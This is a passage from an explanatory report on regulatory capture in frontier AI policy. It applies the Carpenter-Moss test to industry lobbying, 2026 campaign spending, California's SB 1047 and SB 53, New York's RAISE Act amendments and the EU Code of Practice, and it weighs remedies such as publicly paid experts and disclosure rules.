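A customer may refuse to buy a product for almost any reason, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its AI supplier. A safety baseline, by contrast, binds every covered developer, including those that sell nothing to the government, and the public can read it. The Pentagon negotiated privately with one company over how Pentagon staff could use its model. If the Pentagon had won, the public would have been no better protected from a dangerous release by Google or xAI.

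Purchasing could still support a baseline. If the Pentagon bought only independently audited models, developers would have a reason to accept audits before Congress required them. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling may encourage developers to build fewer firm limits into their models, because a developer now risks a designation if the Pentagon thinks those limits could block work that the contract allows.

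## Regulatory capture and how to test for it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry pushes regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Frontier developers have lobbied over, commented on or helped to write nearly every rule that now applies to them, so critics often accuse governments of allowing capture, though this is hard to prove.

### From Stigler to a three-part test

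The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established companies want the state to keep competitors out, and they organize more easily than the customers who bear the cost. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million customers $5 a year each and earns ten companies an extra $4 million each. Few customers would spend a day fighting the rule to save $5, but each company would hire a lobbyist to defend it.

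Stigler also told researchers to infer a law's real purpose from its effects. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture too easy to find, because almost every law benefits someone. Their example is American limits on cotton dust in the workplace. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have survived through inertia or public support.

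Under their own test, an accuser must say what the public interest is, clearly enough that someone else could show the claim to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Beyond showing that the industry had a motive or benefited, the accuser also needs evidence that it intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

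The hardest part of testing for capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims of enacted federal statutes. That works when an agency waters down a law, but less well for American frontier AI rules, because Congress has passed no statute and the disputes are about what the law should say.

Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. They also describe corrosive capture, which Stigler neglected, where companies weaken rules instead of acquiring them. As an example, they cite federal bank regulators who stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the 1990s and early 2000s. The campaign to preempt state AI laws raises the same suspicion, though a strong federal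 law could still serve the public.

Lobbying is not in itself capture. If OpenAI tells a legislator that a draft definition of "incident" would cover every failed login, and the legislator fixes it, the company has improved the law. If OpenAI hid records of serious accidents that the new definition would exclude, it would be misleading the legislator to weaken the law. A selfish motive doesn't prove capture either, since the public can benefit from mandatory safety tests even if a developer supports them only to burden its rivals.

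The test is hard to meet, as Carpenter and Moss admit, and will miss some real cases. Companies rarely publish evidence of their intentions. When the evidence falls short, capture is unproven but still possible.

### How companies influence the rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. The researchers, who conducted the interviews in early 2024, did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They gave the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

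| Channel | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about models | 9 |
| Technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that regulation would be too weak or never come. The counts show how often experts named a channel, not how much it changed any law. The researchers also did not choose the experts at random, and they interviewed them before the AI industry's large spending on the 2026 elections.

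Newer studies have looked for direct evidence of capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), described 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is also broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it includes breaking the law, and a company that violates copyright, for example, may do serious harm without changing the law.

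*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments. But the study didn't test whose advice the agencies followed, and a company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite evidence in public.

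Companies get more meetings with officials than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees put industry's share of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year at 77%. These figures show unequal access, but officials can meet with a company and still refuse what it asks for.

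Officials also depend on developers for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their ignorance seek help from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have another reason to be cautious, because a developer they criticize could stop sharing its models. There seems to be no public evidence that either has softened a finding to keep access.

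Some officials leave to work for AI companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have benefited it. He only partly succeeded, because the final Act relieved open-source models of some duties but kept the main duties for the most capable models. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much such moves have mattered so far. Some expected more of them once companies need people who know how to interpret new rules.

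A shared outlook is the hardest channel of capture to test. One interviewee thought that politicians adopt the views of "the cool tech CEO" because they want to be close to him. But an official may also agree with a company because its evidence is good, or because both had the same training. Carpenter and Moss would call a shared outlook capture only if companies deliberately promoted it for private gain and the public suffered as a result.

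### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It wants federal rules instead of state ones (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First, which favors stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

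The table's figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

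The success rates are weak evidence of the power of money, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who led work on New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, lost his congressional primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on his side. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

Campaign spending didn't reliably win agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out for state AI regulation. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the group also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, who released the draft Great American AI Act two days after his June primary. But Obernolte had argued for federal preemption well before that.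 The group probably backed him because of his views, so its support is poor evidence that the spending changed them.

A super PAC might influence legislators who never receive its money. A state senator who saw Bores lose, for example, might drop a bill to avoid being targeted next. But the threat may have weakened by November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, which gives politicians a reason to fear the industry's support as well as its opposition.

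The campaign spending shows that companies acted with a clear aim, but nobody has yet shown that it changed a federal rule. It may matter more in the next Congress, where Leading the Future needs only enough allies to block a bill, while supporters of regulation need 60 Senate votes to pass one.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Comparing successive versions of a bill is a better test, because it shows exactly what changed. The current laws in California and New York both omit the strongest duties in earlier versions. The table compares the version each legislature first passed with the current law.

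| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 30% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $30 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

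Industry began influencing SB 1047 before it reached the governor. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of these changes in August and publicly credited the company's input. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

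This is unusually good evidence that a company caused a change in a bill. It is weaker evidence of capture, because Wiener called the changes reasonable and the bill still had a release ban and an audit requirement. People could argue either way about whether the public lost, depending on whether they think California needed a specialist agency or that the agency would have lacked experts. The third part of the test is met, but whether the second is met depends on that dispute about the public interest.

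OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection doesn't explain well why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later, since that bill also concentrates on the largest models. His other concern, that SB 1047 could hold back innovation, better explains why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, and the companies had been telling him the same thing.

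Newsom's agreement with the industry on SB 1047 doesn't prove that the industry caused his veto. Prominent academics and Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran a start-up funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Yet the group's June 2025 report supported independent verification of companies' safety claims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controlled the group.

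The removal of SB 53's audit requirement is a stronger candidate for capture. The July 2025 version of the bill required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing it. The final law falls short of the standard in the expert report, which the industry didn't write. However, there is no public evidence of who asked for the removal or why legislators agreed. SB 53 still gives Californians more protection than they had before it passed, so any capture would be weak and corrosive.

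### New York: the governor's changes to the RAISE Act

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later amend it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the governor negotiates these "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. The governor can veto the bill if they refuse, so the sponsor bargains from a weak position.

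Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on changes to the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025, and the legislature enacted them the following March. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the changes removed the audit requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both removals brought the law closer to California's.

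The amendments also added some protection. Hochul's agreement created an office to receive reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), every frontier developer, not just the large ones, must now publish a basic transparency report and avoid false or misleading statements. But a published list of a model's intended uses does not replace an auditor or a ban on unsafe releases.

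Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act in the state senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He named Andreessen Horowitz and described a well-financed campaign of online ads and text messages against the bill. He also said corporate lobbying had undercut many of his accomplishments.

New York comes closest to meeting the whole test. The June 2025 text is a reasonable statement of what both houses thought was in the public interest before the negotiations with the governor. The law then moved away from that text, towards what the industry wanted, while companies and investors campaigned for the change. Gounardes is an interested witness, though, and his account doesn't show what persuaded Hochul. She also had other reasons to copy California. Matching laws create a common standard, and Trump had just signed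 his executive order against state AI laws.

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* records a senate vote of 58 to 1 for the amendments. The vote is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because Hochul had already signed the original act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Emails showing that her office adopted a company's wording without an independent reason would make the case for capture much stronger. Even then it would be weak capture, since New York still has a law that requires prompt incident reports.

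### Industry access to the EU Code

The EU case offers a better standard for testing capture, because the Code of Practice is supposed to implement a statute. The AI Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to those rights.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that large technology companies used their access to the drafting process to weaken the AI Code of Practice. It quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a report by the Observatory and its German counterpart, LobbyControl, says the companies "enjoyed structural advantages". Model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while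 most civil society groups had to rely on large meetings and written comments.

The Commission had already answered complaints about these workshops in the procedure it published when drafting began. It said that model providers needed extra meetings because they were the Code's main addressees, and it promised to share summaries with all participants. Being the main addressees is a good reason to consult the companies on whether a test is technically possible, but a much weaker reason to give them more influence over which risks matter, since the people at risk have at least as much to contribute on that question.

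Complaints about the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice continued to the end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage. The same month, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners would complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) notes that others praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for everyone to follow.

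The clearest change in the text concerned discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies should merely consider. Judged against the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, that looks like a shift away from the public interest. The drafters could partly answer this criticism by saying that the mandatory list was meant for catastrophic risks and that other EU laws already forbid discrimination.

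The evidence supports the claims that access was unequal and that the text was weakened at least once. The companies' access and Meta's paper also show that the industry acted, but not that it caused this change, because the US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. The industry lost on other points, since the final text kept a duty to use outside evaluators in many cases and Meta refused to sign the Code.

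### Do large developers want rules that hurt small ones?

Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that the US government should license the most capable models. Critics accused OpenAI of wanting the kind of regulation Stigler described, which would keep out rivals. The suspicion returned when OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026.

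Neither law does much to protect the companies from competitors, because neither requires any developer to hire an auditor. The companies gave up little by supporting the laws. They would also benefit from having recognized auditors available before the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

The changes to the two bills had mixed effects on developers. Removing the liability shield hurt them, while removing the standards commission and shortening the ban on auditors taking jobs with their clients probably helped them. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for either of the helpful changes. Their support for the final laws therefore shows a shared interest with the legislature rather than capture.

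The thresholds in the state safety laws are a better test of the claim about small rivals. A start-up can't easily fall under these laws, because they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Even then, the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's original act had no revenue test and based the duties on spending on computing power. The amendment that added the test freed well-funded newcomers with few sales from those duties, which is the opposite of what a company trying to block them would want.

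Thresholds don't completely remove the disadvantage. A $5 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, and one with $20 billion only 0.025%. But training a frontier model costs far more than the audit and is a far greater barrier to entry.

The EU Act exposes smaller companies more, because its compute threshold is lower and it has no revenue test. If large developers wanted to burden rivals, they should have favored a low threshold. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees reported industry attempts to raise it, which would have freed more companies from the strictest duties. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers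 against rivals in recent decades.

Moss and Carpenter find Stigler's theory that companies use regulation to keep out competitors hard to reconcile with modern regulation. The evidence on AI fits corrosive capture better. Large developers gain more from avoiding audits and release bans, and from having their existing practices written into law, than from excluding start-ups that can't afford to compete with them anyway. That could change if governments began to license models, since a slow or expensive licensing process would hurt a newcomer more than a company with models already on sale.

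### Reducing the risk of capture

Keeping companies away from regulators altogether would be a mistake. *Regulatory capture and quality* presents a mathematical model in which an industry can spend money on pure persuasion or on producing information that also improves the rules. If officials were completely immune to influence, the industry would have less reason to produce that information. Officials should be less dependent on companies but still hear from them.

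Publicly paid experts would help most. A government could hire 100 specialists at $500,000 each for $50 million a year, less than either of the two large AI networks spent on the midterms. Those specialists could check a company's claim that a test is impossible before legislators delete the test. They should be on the public payroll because technology companies have already helped fund technical staff in Congress, and such staff may be reluctant to challenge their sponsors. High salaries won't be enough if developers can still refuse to show the experts their models.

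Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving one public-interest group the same information and right to sue as the regulator, and a seat in negotiations. In the EU, this would have put a civil society expert in the workshops between model providers and the Code's chairs. The group would need money for technical staff, and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets. It could itself be captured, especially if it relied on donations from a developer, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

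Disclosure would make the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test easier to check. If New York had to publish every draft and written request that companies sent the governor during negotiations over a chapter amendment, anyone could see whether the proposal to drop the audit duty came from a company. A list of meetings would reveal much less, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected disclosure of meetings to help only slightly. Companies can also still fund advertising through nonprofits that don't name their donors.

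Limits on staff movement involve a harder trade-off. A two-year ban on joining a developer would stop an official from going easy on a likely employer, but it would also discourage engineers from joining government. A narrower rule could bar officials only from working for companies they had supervised and from lobbying their old colleagues. Government would lose fewer applicants, though former officials could still advise their new employers privately.

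Having several regulators protects the public only if companies must satisfy all of them. Suppose a developer has an independent 30% chance of capturing each regulator. If three regulators can each enforce the rules, the developer must capture all three to escape, and it has less than a 3% chance of doing so. If it can choose which of the three will supervise it, it needs to capture only one, and its chance rises to about 66%. California, New York and Illinois are closer to the first arrangement, because a developer that sells nationwide can't choose among their attorneys general. The chances are not independent in practice, though, since a governor may copy a neighbor's weaker law, as Hochul did.
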